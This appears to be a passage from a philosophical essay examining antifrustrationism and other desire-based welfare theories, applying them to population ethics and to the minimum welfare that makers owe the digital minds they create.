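Worlds A and B are equally good. C is worse than either, because Bo has frustrated desires there and Ada gains nothing. D is better than C. The principle doesn't rank A against D, since Ada is better off in D and Bo is better off in A. The totals make it a tie, at −5 each, but this means something only if Ada's numbers and Bo's are on the same scale. (No world is better than an empty one on this principle.)

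Someone who thinks that a large population shouldn't count as worse merely for being large could minimise average frustration instead, but this has some strange results. Two minds at −30 and −10 average −20. Adding a third at −15 improves the average to about −18.3, although the newcomer is frustrated and nobody else gains anything. If never existing is worth zero, Fehige's principle correctly treats the addition as making things worse. An engineer could also reduce average frustration from 10 to 1 by adding nine perfectly satisfied minds to the composer's world, while the composer still had no listener.

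One could also average frustration over desires. Mina's desires have a total strength of 82, of which 30, or 37 per cent, is frustrated. Adding the ten satisfied interests would lower this to 16 per cent, so satisfied desires would again compensate for her brother. Hemmerich discusses a related view, proportionalism, which takes the strength of a person's satisfied desires, subtracts that of her realised aversions, and divides the result by the strength of all her desires and aversions. A person whose only attitude is a realised aversion of strength 10 scores −1, the lowest possible score. Absurdly, her score rises to −0.5 if she also acquires an unsatisfied desire of strength 10.

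### How strong a desire is

The strength of a feeling is a poor guide to the strength of a desire. Mariqueo-Russell points out in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that people want to keep their jobs but usually feel nothing about it until their jobs are in danger. Behaviour can mislead too, since an ex-smoker may give in to a craving that is weaker overall than her wish to stay off cigarettes.

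Some preferences can't be represented by assigning a number to the strength of each desire. Greaves and Lederman imagine a person who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. If she preferred each dessert because she desired it more strongly, her desire for ice cream would have to be stronger than itself. They also describe Ahmed, who prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly believes that he would otherwise miss the seven o'clock train. Counting only what people want for its own sake would exclude Ahmed's preference, but it wouldn't resolve the cycle in the dessert preferences.

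Comparing different minds is harder still. Suppose Ada has desires of strength 5 and 3. She would make the same choices if the strengths were 50 and 30, because only the ratio affects how she trades one desire for the other, but the total across several minds would change a great deal. If an engineer can fulfil either Ada's desire of strength 5 or one of the composer's of strength 4, fulfilling Ada's prevents more frustration. Doubling the composer's scale turns the 4 into an 8, so fulfilling the composer's desire then prevents more.

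A program could store a number for the strength of each desire, but these numbers might not make digital minds easier to compare. Multiplying them all by a hundred might leave a mind's behaviour unchanged, and it would be odd to conclude that the mind now cared a hundred times as much. The feeling-based definition at least provides something to compare, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure the strength of such feelings in a new kind of mind. Giving every mind the same total weight avoids the measurement but brings back the problem of the thermostat.

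Durations raise a similar problem. Digital minds may run much faster than calendar time, so a formula that multiplies by time needs to specify whether it uses calendar or subjective time. Subjective time seems fairer, since a slow mind and a fast one with the same history could then get the same score. A floor that applies one number to every mind needs these common scales as much as a total does.

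Desires that are already satisfied when they arise, like Gertrude's wish to live past 70, add nothing to the negative total. But antifrustrationism has a problem with desires that could never have been satisfied. Hemmerich recalls that when a school friend told him about Euler's identity, an elegant equation, he formed a desire for it to be true. If the friend had misremembered the equation, antifrustrationism implies that this desire would have harmed Hemmerich until he gave it up. This is about as hard to believe as the claim that he benefited from hoping the correct equation was true.

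### Desires that change

Skow mentions someone who wants chocolate cake on his next birthday but will no longer want it when he gets it. On the simple theory, his present desire is fulfilled because he will get the cake. Such cases become serious when the earlier desire is strong or lasts a long time.

Suppose the composer wants its last work to be a symphony, with strength 4, for ten years. It then changes its mind and wants a string quartet instead, with strength 9, for one year. Writing the quartet would frustrate the old desire and add 40 to the total frustration, while writing the symphony would frustrate the new desire and add 9. The formula therefore implies that the composer should write the symphony, even though it no longer wants to.

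One solution is to count a desire only at the strength it has when it is satisfied or frustrated, a view that Mariqueo-Russell calls simple concurrentism. The old wish for a symphony then no longer counts. But a driver's sudden urge to shout at another motorist may be stronger, for a minute, than his wish to finish a book he has worked on for years. Simple concurrentism implies that frustrating the urge harms him more. It also implies that if his enthusiasm for the book dips just before he finishes it, finishing does him much less good than it would have done a moment earlier. Mariqueo-Russell would let both the average strength of a desire and the time it lasts affect how much it counts. One way to do this is to multiply strength by time, which gives a better result for the driver but makes the old wish for a symphony count again.

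Simple concurrentism also makes it easy to cheat with created minds. An engineer could delete the composer's wish for a listener a minute before the music became unplayable, and no frustration would count against her. Voorhoeve thinks a measure of welfare should include people's preferences about which preferences to have, so the deletion would count as a loss if the composer would rather keep its wish. But Voorhoeve acknowledges that these preferences are very difficult to use as a measure because they can change too. An engineer who can remove the composer's wish for a listener can presumably also remove its wish to keep that wish.

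## What the theory implies about creating anyone at all

If the value of a life is minus its total frustration, no life can score above zero, and the surest way to prevent unmet desires is not to create the mind that would have them. Suppose someone adds a person with lifetime frustration *F* to a world with total value *V*. Leaving aside her effects on others, the new total is *V* − *F*. This equals *V* if all her desires are fulfilled and is lower if even one is not.

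Under antifrustrationism, creating a person never makes the world better as far as her own welfare is concerned, and it almost always makes the world worse, because everybody has some unmet desires. Under orexigenicism, she would add *T* − 2*F*, which is positive if less than half of her desires, by strength, are frustrated. Fehige, who accepted what antifrustrationism implies, wrote that "nothing can be better than an empty world" (quoted in Knutsson 2024).

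### The repugnant conclusion

This pessimism at least seems to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which many otherwise plausible views imply. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes one argument that leads to that conclusion. A woman is ill, and if she conceives now, her child will have a permanent handicap, but a child conceived a few months later would not. Most people think she should wait, though not for the sake of the child she would have now, because waiting means having a different child. A natural explanation is that the better outcome is the one with more of whatever makes life worth living. But this implies that enough lives barely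 worth living would be better than a smaller number of good ones.

Antifrustrationism can explain the woman's case without that principle. If the first child's life would contain frustration of 40 and the later child's 25, waiting is better by 15. For the child's welfare alone, having no child would be better still. The table compares four worlds by the orexigenicist balance and by the negative total.

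| World | People | *T* each | *F* each | Balance | Negative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splendid | 10 billion | 100 | 5 | +900 billion | −50 billion |
| Crowded | 1 trillion | 100 | 49.5 | +1,000 billion | −49,500 billion |
| Potato | 1 trillion | 1 | 0 | +1,000 billion | 0 |
| Empty | None | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The crowded world is better than the splendid one if we weigh satisfied desires against frustrated ones, but far worse if we count only the frustrated ones, because each extra person adds more frustration.

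Parfit had another argument for the repugnant conclusion, the Mere Addition Paradox. It starts with a population of very well-off people and adds others whose lives are somewhat less good but still well worth living, which hardly seems to make things worse. It then evens out everyone's welfare at a level slightly above the new average, which seems an improvement. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. An antifrustrationist rejects the first addition unless the newcomers get everything they want.

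The potato world is more awkward for antifrustrationism. Parfit imagined the best things in life disappearing one by one, first Mozart, then Haydn, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" were left. Suppose a trillion people mildly want background music and potatoes, want nothing else, and always get both. Their world scores zero, so it ranks above the splendid one. The antifrustrationist can reply that the world's size is irrelevant, since one contented potato eater would score the same, and so would an empty world. That is a fair answer to anyone who objected to quantity making up for quality, but it won't satisfy someone who simply thought a world with Mozart in it was better.

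### Empty worlds and nearly perfect ones

Under antifrustrationism, a world of ten billion people who get everything they want, except that one of them once misses a bus she wanted to catch, is worse than a world in which nobody ever lived. If her desire had strength 1, the populated world scores −1 and the empty world scores 0. Many people find this harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion.

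Fehige replied, in a passage Knutsson also quotes, that even a perfect life is only neutral, so a tiny frustration is just "one tiny departure from neutrality towards badness". He agrees that it would be surprising if a tiny frustration could turn something very good into something bad, but his view doesn't imply that. He compares the perfect life to a barrel filled to the rim, which is only slightly less full than it could be after one glass of water is taken out.

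The barrel comparison explains why such a small loss can change the sign of a life's value. But the critic's main objection was that a full barrel is worth no more than no barrel. The theory also gives a nearly perfect human life the same score, −1, as the life of a very simple creature whose only desire, of strength 1, went unfulfilled. Hardly anyone choosing between those two lives would be indifferent.

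Some philosophers are content with the empty world. Knutsson cites Robert Huseby, who defends sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is that everyone has enough. Huseby accepts that, on this view, an empty world is among the best conceivable in terms of welfare, and he doesn't find this very troubling. Knutsson agrees, and thinks population ethics looks unsolved largely because many philosophers insist on avoiding such results. Philosophers already disagreed about this early in the field's history. In 1968 Timothy Sprigge called it absurd to hold that having children is almost bound to be wrong, and a year later Hermann Vetter rejected the requirement that any ethics must permit having children.

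Knutsson is right that a widely shared intuition isn't a proof. An antifrustrationist can also partly explain this intuition. People who imagine an empty world tend to imagine losing the present one, which nearly everyone strongly wants to continue. But the comparison is with a world that never had anyone in it, where nobody loses anything. Even with that in mind, most people will probably still prefer the world with the ten billion and the missed bus.

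### Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists eight critiques of Fehige's view and picks out those by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug as the most interesting. Their wider work on population challenges different parts of the theory.

In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) proved that no theory of the value of populations can meet several conditions that he considered intuitively appealing and logically weak. Knutsson replies that most of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems assume that making people with positive welfare even better off can make up for someone else's negative welfare. An antifrustrationist doesn't think welfare can be positive, so she can readily reject that assumption.

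Antifrustrationism has more trouble with what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding tormented lives can be better than adding good ones. According to the Stanford entry, this follows from critical-level theories, on which a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. Antifrustrationism ranks worlds as an extreme theory of this kind would. A person's orexigenicist welfare is *T* − 2*F*. Subtracting a critical level of *T*, the welfare they would have if they got everything they wanted, leaves −2*F*. This is twice the antifrustrationist score, so the ranking is the same.

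For example, suppose an engineer must add either one tormented mind at −1,000 or 2,000 minds that each get everything they want except for one wish of strength 1. The totals are −1,000 and −2,000, so antifrustrationism implies that she should add the tormented mind. The antifrustrationist may reply that this isn't the Sadistic Conclusion because none of the 2,000 lives is positive, but that only repeats the claim the critic finds incredible.

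A better reply borrows from Clark Wolf's theory, which, as Knutsson describes it, ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Missing out on one small wish isn't misery, so the outcome with the 2,000 minds would rank higher. The drawback is that the theory needs a sharp line between misery and milder frustration, and no number of disappointments just short of that line could outweigh one life just beyond it.

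Without such a line, the theory also has its own repugnant conclusion. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, extends the Very Repugnant Conclusion to views on which welfare is never positive. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of −2, and adding 1,000 people at −10,000 would somehow raise each of the ten billion to −1.9. The total improves from −20 billion to −19.01 billion, so the theory implies that it is better to create the 1,000 terrible lives. Those lives would at least relieve other people's frustration, whereas on the orexigenicist balance, terrible lives can be worth creating merely so that people who lack nothing can have additional satisfied desires.

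Ryberg (1996), in *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?*, challenges the motive for adopting the theory. He suggests that Parfit's conclusion is acceptable, in which case avoiding it is no great merit. He also doubts that rival theories block every version of it, and the potato world gives some support to that doubt. The best reply is that antifrustrationism doesn't depend on the repugnant conclusion. If it is hard to believe that Kate gains from her wish about the red tree, it is hard whether or not Parfit's conclusion is acceptable.

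Many preference theorists would like a view that avoids both extremes in the title of Danielsson's 1996 paper, *Between the Repugnant and the Gloomy?* An obvious compromise is to give a satisfied desire some positive value, but less than the negative value of an equally strong frustrated one. If satisfaction is worth a tenth of a desire's strength, each life in the splendid world scores 9.5 − 5, or +4.5, for a total of +45 billion, which is no longer gloomy. But each life in the potato world now scores +0.1, for a total of +100 billion, so the repugnant conclusion returns. A smaller fraction doesn't help, because at any fraction above zero, enough potato eaters will outscore the splendid world, and below one nineteenth the splendid world scores less than an empty one. An antifrustrationist can fairly call this compromise unstable, though a theorist who abandoned simple addition might still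 find a better one.

Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that coming into existence can benefit or harm a person, because existing can be better or worse for her than never existing. An antifrustrationist can grant that this comparison makes sense. She accepts that coming into existence can harm a person but denies that it can benefit her, because she thinks nothing in a life is good enough to make existence the better option. The dispute is therefore about the value of a satisfied desire.

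Bykvist, an opponent of Holtug's, poses a more serious problem for antifrustrationists. In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, he holds that nothing has value for you if you don't exist, not even neutral value. Fehige's Pareto principle treats never existing as exactly as good for a person as having all her desires fulfilled. If Bykvist is right, that comparison can't be made, because never existing has no value for her. Antifrustrationists could instead compare worlds, and say that a world with an extra satisfied desire is no better than one without it. That seems coherent, but they could no longer say that the empty world is best because it is worse for nobody.

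### Dying with plans and without them

Philosophers usually say that death is bad because of the good things it takes away. Dietz points out that a theorist who gives no value to new satisfied desires can't say this about most of what a longer life would bring. On antifrustrationism, death can be bad for someone only because it frustrates desires.

Antifrustrationism can explain why death is worse than living on for many adults. Let *D* be the total strength of the desires that a person's death would frustrate, and *F* the frustration that the rest of her life would bring. Death is worse for her than living on if *D* is greater than *F*. Suppose a woman wants to see her daughter grow up, with strength 60, and to finish a book, with strength 40. Her *D* is 100, so if *F* is 30, dying is worse for her by 70.

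Dietz's examples of people who fit the account badly are a newborn infant, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover. None of them has significant desires about the long-term future, yet a long and conventionally good life would seem to benefit each of them greatly. Antifrustrationism even implies that a painless death can be better for the infant than living on. If its *D* is close to zero and its *F* would be 30, death is better for it by almost 30.

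The feeling-based definition of desire helps with the teenager's case. He never thinks about being forty, but a clear view of a good life at forty might well attract him, and a desire requires only a disposition to be attracted. The lover may have such dispositions too, unless grief has suppressed them. The infant can't form a clear view of the future at all. Its parents want it to live, which is a powerful reason not to kill it, but their desire only explains why the death is bad for them, not why it would be bad for the infant.

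A note by the Center for Reducing Suffering on an argument by Theron Pummer raises a related puzzle. It seems strange that a being would abruptly go from having no interest in continued existence to having one. An antifrustrationist can say that the desire to continue existing grows gradually. But with an *F* of 30, death still benefits the child until its desires about the future reach strength 30, and harms it only after that.

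Weighting desires by how long people hold them causes a further problem. If a man has wanted since the age of ten never to die, with strength 1, then dying at thirty counts as −20 and dying at eighty as −70, so judged by this wish alone, it is better for him to die young. Most people have more modest wishes, such as to be alive next year or to see a wedding, and living longer fulfils those.

### Whether removing a being can be an improvement

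Killing someone doesn't undo the frustration she has already had, but it prevents any more. So painlessly removing a being counts as an improvement whenever *F* is greater than *D*. Suppose a mind's desire to keep running has strength 20 (*D*), and its remaining life would contain frustration of 30 (*F*). Shutting it down scores −20 and leaving it on scores −30, so the theory ranks the shutdown higher even if the mind begs its maker not to do it.

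A stronger wish to live protects a mind only as long as the wish lasts. On antifrustrationism, removing a desire is as good as satisfying it, as with the pill that would cure Beth of wanting to leave prison. An engineer could therefore delete the mind's wish to keep running and then switch the mind off, for a score of 0. Counting past desires would block this, since yesterday's wish to keep running would still go unmet. But past desires would then have to count in other cases too, including the composer's old wish for its last work to be a symphony.

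Other theories have similarly unpleasant results. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that many consequentialist views in principle endorse killing people and replacing them with far better-off beings, even if those killed would have had excellent lives. Antifrustrationism never recommends killing someone for the sake of a replacement's welfare, because that welfare can add no value, but it can recommend killing someone without replacing them.

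Applied to everyone at once, this is the old objection that negative utilitarians should welcome the end of the world. Fricke replied by counting people's strong desire to go on living. But only a limited number of people have that desire at any one time, whereas frustration keeps accumulating as long as humanity continues. Suppose eight billion people would each suffer 100 units of frustration by dying now and 30 by living on. Extinction would produce 800 billion units. If humanity continues, each generation of the same size adds 240 billion, so the present generation and three more would produce 960 billion. Desires about the survival of humanity would add to the frustration extinction causes, but the frustration from continuing would exceed any fixed total if the future is long enough.

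### From a ranking to a decision

These conclusions come from adding up frustration across everybody. Fehige's Pareto principle does not rank extinction as better or worse, because extinction would be worse for the living and better for people who would otherwise exist later. Even a complete ranking of worlds wouldn't settle what anyone ought to do. Somebody could agree that an empty world would be best and still hold that killing is wrong, or that people may have children even if doing so doesn't produce the best outcome.

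Other beings' desires can also be a reason to create a mind. If a mind would have a lifetime score of −5 but would prevent 40 units of frustration in its users, creating it improves the total by 35. The theory is slightly chilling in that only a new mind's effects on others can count in favour of creating it, since its own prospects are at best neutral.

A theorist may also value things other than avoiding frustration, such as love or knowledge. If she ranks worlds by frustration first and uses these goods only to break ties, a perfect world ranks above an empty one, but an empty world still ranks above one with ten billion people whose only frustration is a single missed bus. To reverse that second ranking, she has to let the other goods outweigh some frustration. She can then say that most people's lives are worth creating, but she also has to explain why enough of those goods couldn't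 justify killing and replacing someone, which is the difficulty McMahan raised for Singer.

### Counting needs instead of desires

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to make negative utilitarianism more acceptable by counting only the fundamental needs to avoid suffering and to rule oneself. He treats frustrating either need as equally bad and excludes desires such as wanting a new smartphone every other year.

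The first step in his procedure is to determine whether something would frustrate a being's fundamental needs and whether the being accepts this. If the being accepts it, nobody has a duty to intervene. If the being doesn't accept the frustration but can avoid it unaided, doing so is prudent rather than morally required. If it needs help, others have a provisional duty to give it, which stands unless helping would frustrate someone else's fundamental needs. In that case, the decision requires a fuller ethical analysis, which draws on such things as logic, common sense and proportionality.

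The need for self-rule gives people a provisional right to live, even if their deaths would reduce suffering. It also means that humanity has no duty to die out, though Häyry still thinks it would be rational to choose to do so. Nobody may push a button that makes humanity disappear, because humanity can accept its continued suffering, and dissenters may end only their own lives. He extends some of this protection to other animals, since they generally behave as if they want to survive.

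This works well for those who already exist, though it treats humanity as a single agent that can consent on behalf of its unhappy members. Häyry is much stricter about creating anyone. Would-be parents may have an autonomous wish for a child, but fulfilling it exposes the child to pain, anguish and restricted autonomy, and the child's happiness doesn't count. He concludes that they have a strong provisional duty not to reproduce, but defers the final judgement because the parents' and child's needs conflict. This will only partly reassure critics who disliked the original theory because it seemed to condemn parenthood.

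Replacing desires with needs also changes what a maker owes a mind that already exists. The composer is content and works as it likes, so on Häyry's account its unmet wish for a listener would probably count no more than a wish for a new phone.

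## Ways a minimum could treat unmet desires

A welfare floor can permit some unmet desires even if every unmet desire is bad for the mind that has it, because a floor sets how much badness a maker may allow, and that amount needn't be zero. A child may want a dog for years while her parents refuse because their flat is small. On most desire theories this is bad for her, but hardly anyone would conclude that her parents were wrong to have her.

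To get from "frustration is bad" to "no frustration is permissible", we need another premise. The most promising is that nobody may create a mind whose life is worse for it than never existing. If antifrustrationism is true, this premise is enough, because a single unmet wish makes a life worse than never existing. The same premise is much less restrictive for orexigenicists, because on their view a life with some unmet wishes can still be much better than never existing.

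The antifrustrationist's result is an odd minimum, though, because makers would have to guarantee every mind a perfect life. An antifrustrationist who wants a minimum that makers could meet has to drop the premise and let them create minds whose lives are slightly worse for them than nothing. Allowing this sounds callous, although her theory implies that almost every human is already born into such a life.

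Another possible premise is that makers must not cause a harm they could have avoided without making the mind worse off. Under antifrustrationism, leaving out a desire makes a mind no worse off unless the desire would have helped to fulfil others, so this premise would also rule out nearly all frustration. But it doesn't take into account anyone except the new mind. A mind that looks after thousands of patients may do it better if it wants them to recover, and that desire will be frustrated whenever a patient doesn't.

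One could also appeal to consent. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes a "consent-based" negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to any wish not to have existed. Suppose someone could create 100 people, of whom 99 would be glad to exist and one would wish she had never been born. On the strict version, it is better to create none of them. The same applies within a life. Suppose a man agrees to a ten-minute ordeal for a later reward. He stands by his decision for nine and a half minutes, but for the worst half-minute he is in such agony that he wishes he had never agreed. On the strict version, that wish takes priority over his consent during the rest of the ordeal. On a weaker version, gladness can outweigh such moments if they are rare and mild enough.

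Even the strict version of the consent requirement doesn't forbid unmet desires in themselves. The child who wants a dog and doesn't have one may never wish she hadn't been born. Consent would rule out all frustration only if we treated every unmet desire as a rejection of the life that contains it, and people who want things they can't have are seldom rejecting their lives.

### Five possible rules

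If a floor can allow some frustration, we need to know how much and what kind. As before, *T* is the total strength of a mind's desires and *F* is the strength of the frustrated ones, ignoring how long each desire lasts. Here are five rules a floor might use.

- The zero rule forbids any frustrated desire, so *F* must be 0.
- A cap allows frustration up to a fixed total. The examples below use a cap of 20.
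- The balance rule requires fulfilled desires to outweigh frustrated ones, so *T* − 2*F* must be above 0.
- The protected-class rule forbids the frustration of certain desires and ignores the rest. It might protect strong desires, desires that are central to the mind's life, or aversions.
- The felt-frustration rule ignores frustration that the mind doesn't feel. In its strictest form, it forbids all the frustration that the mind does feel.

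To compare them, imagine three minds. The first, the stargazer, sorts telescope images and is content. It wishes, with strength 4, that a certain distant star had a planet with oceans. The star has no planets, and nobody will ever find out. The stargazer's other desires, which have a total strength of 46, are all fulfilled.

The tutor teaches languages and gets nearly everything it wants, but it badly misses a student who has stopped coming. Its wish to go on teaching her has strength 30, and its fulfilled desires have a total strength of 70.

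The idle mind wants nothing. It hears a faint hum, which neither pleases nor bothers it.

| Rule | Stargazer | Tutor | Idle mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero rule | Fails (*F* = 4) | Fails (*F* = 30) | Passes |
| Cap of 20 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Balance rule | Passes (+42) | Passes (+40) | Fails (0) |
| Protected class: desires of strength 20 or more | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Felt frustration | Passes | Fails | Passes |

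Only the balance rule excludes the idle mind. An antifrustrationist has no reason to adopt that rule, because it counts fulfilled desires as a good that can make up for frustrated ones. An orexigenicist could allow the idle mind too, by requiring only that the balance not be negative. It isn't clear that creating the idle mind would wrong it. Someone who objects to creating it probably thinks a mind should have some good in its life, which a minimum that measures only frustration doesn't require.

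The tutor fails four of the rules, which seems severe, since plenty of people with good lives miss somebody that much. Even on its worst evenings, the tutor might rather have taught the student and lost her than never have met her. Toby Ord's similar objection to negative utilitarianism, discussed in Reducing Suffering, is that if everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, a rule against doing so is worse for everyone. A maker could accommodate the tutor by raising the cap to 40, but the zero rule and the strict felt-frustration rule don't allow a trade that the tutor itself endorses.

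### Where the rules come apart

The cap, the protected class and the felt-frustration rule give the same verdicts on these three minds, but small changes to a mind can make the rules disagree. If the stargazer had a hundred more wishes about stars, each of strength 1 and all unmet, its *F* would rise to 104 and break the cap. None would be strong or felt, so the stargazer would still pass the other two rules.

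The results are different for the composer. Its unmet wish for a listener has strength 10, which is under the cap, and the composer never feels the frustration. It probably passes the balance rule as well, since its work gives it much of what it wants. But the wish is close to the centre of its life, so anyone who thinks the engineer failed the composer, and finds the zero rule too strict, has reason to consider a floor that protects central desires. A floor that protects aversions might give the same result, depending on whether a disposition to grieve counts as an aversion.

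It is hard to say which desires deserve protection. Scanlon (1975) argued in *Preference and urgency* that going by people's preferences alone gives very counterintuitive answers about whose claims are most urgent. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. This doesn't give other people as strong a reason to help with the monument as they would have to help him get enough to eat. If that is right, whether a desire is protected should depend on what it is for, not just on how intense it is.

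Bruenig, a blogger writing about whether to give people cash or benefits in kind, thinks Scanlon's argument is very wrong. One reason to agree with him is that giving the man food when he would rather have stone overrides his own view of what matters in his life. Scanlon himself thought the reasons for preferring an objective standard were inconclusive and possibly circular. Unlike the man's neighbours, a maker can avoid giving a mind a wish that competes with its basic needs. But those needs may be unfamiliar, and a list of protected desires that starts with food and shelter might protect nothing that a digital mind cares about.

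The felt-frustration rule is easier to apply, but it misses some serious wrongs. If someone handles an unconscious patient's body in a way she would hate and she never finds out, she feels no frustration, but her desire that nobody do this seems to be part of why it is wrong. A maker could wrong a paused mind in the same way by reading its private diary to visitors before restarting it.

The opposite problem is that a mind can get what it wants and still suffer. Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured. The torture is agony, and the desire grows stronger while it lasts. He suggests that an artificial mind could end up like this if the output of its emotional centre had its sign flipped before reaching the part that motivates it. If we attribute desires on the basis of behaviour, the pig gets what it wants and its situation passes all five rules. A rule that protects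 aversions would cover this case if being in agony involves being repelled by it. Otherwise, a minimum based on frustration needs a separate limit on pain.

A cap has to be a finite number, but some people report preferences that no finite number fits. Tomasik mentions someone who would refuse a single second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, that preference is infinitely strong, so one second of torture would exceed any cap. Tomasik would treat it as extremely strong but finite, partly so that one person's preference doesn't outweigh everybody else's. That seems sensible, but the maker or a regulator would then have to decide how strong a desire can be.

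The balance rule has the same problem with trivial desires that Hemmerich found in Gertrude's case. An engineer could bring a badly frustrated mind up to the minimum by adding a few hundred wishes that have already come true. Vinding raises a more general doubt in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*. Many moral theories assume that goods such as pleasure can outweigh suffering, but their defenders rarely explain in what sense this happens or what justifies it. Within one life, at least a partial answer is that the person may accept the trade-off, as the tutor does.

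A maker may still find it hard to tell whether a mind accepts its life as a whole. Vinding reports a pilot study in which Thomas Metzinger contacted students by phone at random times and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72 per cent of the time. Metzinger suspects that people think their lives are better than their individual experiences suggest. He admits that the result isn't significant, and someone might not want to relive an ordinary experience, such as a bus ride, even if nothing was wrong with it. But a maker who relied only on a mind's summary of its life could miss a good deal of frustration.

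### When the maker can't be sure

A maker has to decide whether to create a mind before she knows which of its desires will be fulfilled. Suppose a mind will have 200 desires, each of strength 1 and each with an independent 99 per cent chance of fulfilment. The chance that all of them are fulfilled is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. The mind will therefore probably break the zero rule, even though almost all of its desires are likely to be fulfilled. To be 99 per cent sure of meeting the rule, the maker would have to reduce each desire's risk of going unfulfilled to about 1 in 20,000.

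A floor could instead limit expected frustration, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. Here that is 200 × 0.01, or 2, so the maker may go ahead if the limit is 5. A limit of 5 on actual frustration would usually give the same result, since the mind stays within it about 98 per cent of the time. But if she makes a thousand such minds, she should expect about sixteen to exceed the limit, although each looked acceptable beforehand.

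But expected frustration treats very different risks alike. A mind with one desire of strength 1,000 and a 0.2 per cent chance that the desire goes unmet also has an expected frustration of 2. If someone makes 500 such minds, on average 499 get what they want and one ends up at −1,000. The floor was supposed to stop some minds' good fortune from making up for another's misery, and averaging over outcomes partly allows this again. Vinding discusses Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose people live wonderful lives on condition that one child lives in squalor in a basement. The case of the 500 minds is less disturbing, because each faces the same small risk and nobody's happiness depends on the unlucky one's misery. Even so, the unlucky mind could reasonably ask why its maker took such a risk with it.

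The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose all 200 small desires depend on one computer that has a 99 per cent chance of staying online. Expected frustration is still 2, but if the computer goes offline, every desire is frustrated and *F* is 200. This design meets the zero rule far more often than the independent one, and stays under a limit of 5 slightly more often. A floor based only on how often minds exceed the limit would favour this design, so it would also have to take into account how far they exceed it.

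A limit on expected frustration, together with a tighter limit on the chance of disaster, seems more reasonable for deciding whether to create a mind than a limit on actual frustration. Two engineers might take identical precautions and get different results through luck, and it would be strange to say that only one of them was permitted to create a mind. Actual frustration matters more afterwards, when some minds have turned out badly and their maker has to decide what to do for them.

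### Whether makers owe a mind what it wants

The engineer could phone the tutor's student and ask her to come back. The tutor obviously has a reason to want this, but it is less obvious that anyone else does.

Thomas Nagel thought that one person's desire often gives others little or no reason to help satisfy it. In his example, which Korsgaard (1993) discusses in *The Reasons We Can Share*, someone's desire to climb Kilimanjaro may give them a good reason to climb it without giving others a reason to help. Pain is different, since anyone has a reason to want someone's bad headache to stop. Philosophers call reasons that apply to everyone agent-neutral, and reasons that apply only to a particular person agent-relative.

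Nagel thought everybody has some reason to care whether people achieve their ambitions, because success is pleasant and failure painful. He even thought that if a man can't learn all the Beethoven sonatas by heart, it would be better if he didn't want to. This conclusion resembles antifrustrationism, but Nagel based it on the pain of failure rather than on the unfulfilled desire itself.

Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, agrees with Nagel. Many people in Boston desperately wanted the Red Sox to win the 2004 World Series. Their happiness when the team won gave others, even fans of the rival Yankees, some reason to think the win was good for the people who had wanted it. But on Hausman's view, the preference had no moral importance to others apart from that happiness. A medical case also supports him. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and thousands of strangers hope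 that one recovers, though they will never hear what happens. If preferences alone gave everyone reasons, doctors would have a reason to treat the popular patient first, which seems unfair to the other.

If Nagel and Hausman are right, the argument for forbidding frustration has a second gap. The lack of a listener could be bad for the composer without giving anyone else much reason to do something about it. A minimum would then have to be based mainly on how minds feel, or on people's freedom and general opportunity to pursue their aims, which Nagel also thought everyone has reason to care about. On that basis, the engineer might owe the composer a place to publish its music but not an audience, which many human composers also lack.

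Korsgaard thinks Nagel underrates ambitions. Most people can explain theirs with reasons that others can understand and might come to share. A mountaineer, for example, may talk about the views or about overcoming her fears. Korsgaard argues that we should help people with their ends out of respect for the people, whether or not we find the ends valuable ourselves. This can't be a duty to promote everyone's ambitions, since nobody could do that. But you do have a reason to help someone close by who urgently needs help with an ambition. This applies to a mind's maker, since few people are closer to that mind.

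But her account doesn't support every desire. She considers the wish to have a statue of oneself on campus after one's death, calls it a stupid piece of vanity, and suggests that it may give even the person who has it no reason to act. The composer could probably explain why its music is worth hearing, but someone whose maker simply installed a wish for a red tree might be unable to give any reason for it.

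Another, simpler reply to Nagel and Hausman is that they are describing bystanders. The Yankees fans didn't make anyone in Boston love the Red Sox, but the engineer created the composer's wish. Dietz holds that once the hypnotised woman wants the book, other people have an altruistic reason to buy it for her; the hypnotist, who caused the desire, presumably has a stronger reason.

Nagel's explanation gives this reply some support. He thought that, very roughly, desires we adopt give reasons only to us, while everyone has reason to promote the fulfillment of involuntary desires. A chosen aim matters from the point of view of the person who chose it, and others needn't share that point of view. But the composer didn't choose to want a listener. If its maker chose for it, the usual reason for leaving people to their own projects is much weaker. Awkwardly, though, the engineer would seem to owe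 the composer less if it later reflected on its wish and adopted it.

Parenthood is probably a better guide. Nagel accepted that people have special obligations to their children, but few people think these include getting a child everything she wants. A father who has trained his daughter for the Olympics since she was four still owes her more than a father whose daughter took up running by herself. He should pay for a coach if he can, be honest about her chances and help her find something else if she fails. He doesn't have to get her onto the team, and he must not sabotage her rivals.

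Something similar seems right for makers. The engineer should make a reasonable effort to find the composer an audience, because she gave it the wish and could have left it out. She may ring the tutor's student, but if the student prefers another teacher, there is nothing more she should do. Nobody can fulfil the stargazer's wish, so any complaint has to be about installing it in the first place. That complaint looks weak if the wish came from a general curiosity that the stargazer also enjoys.

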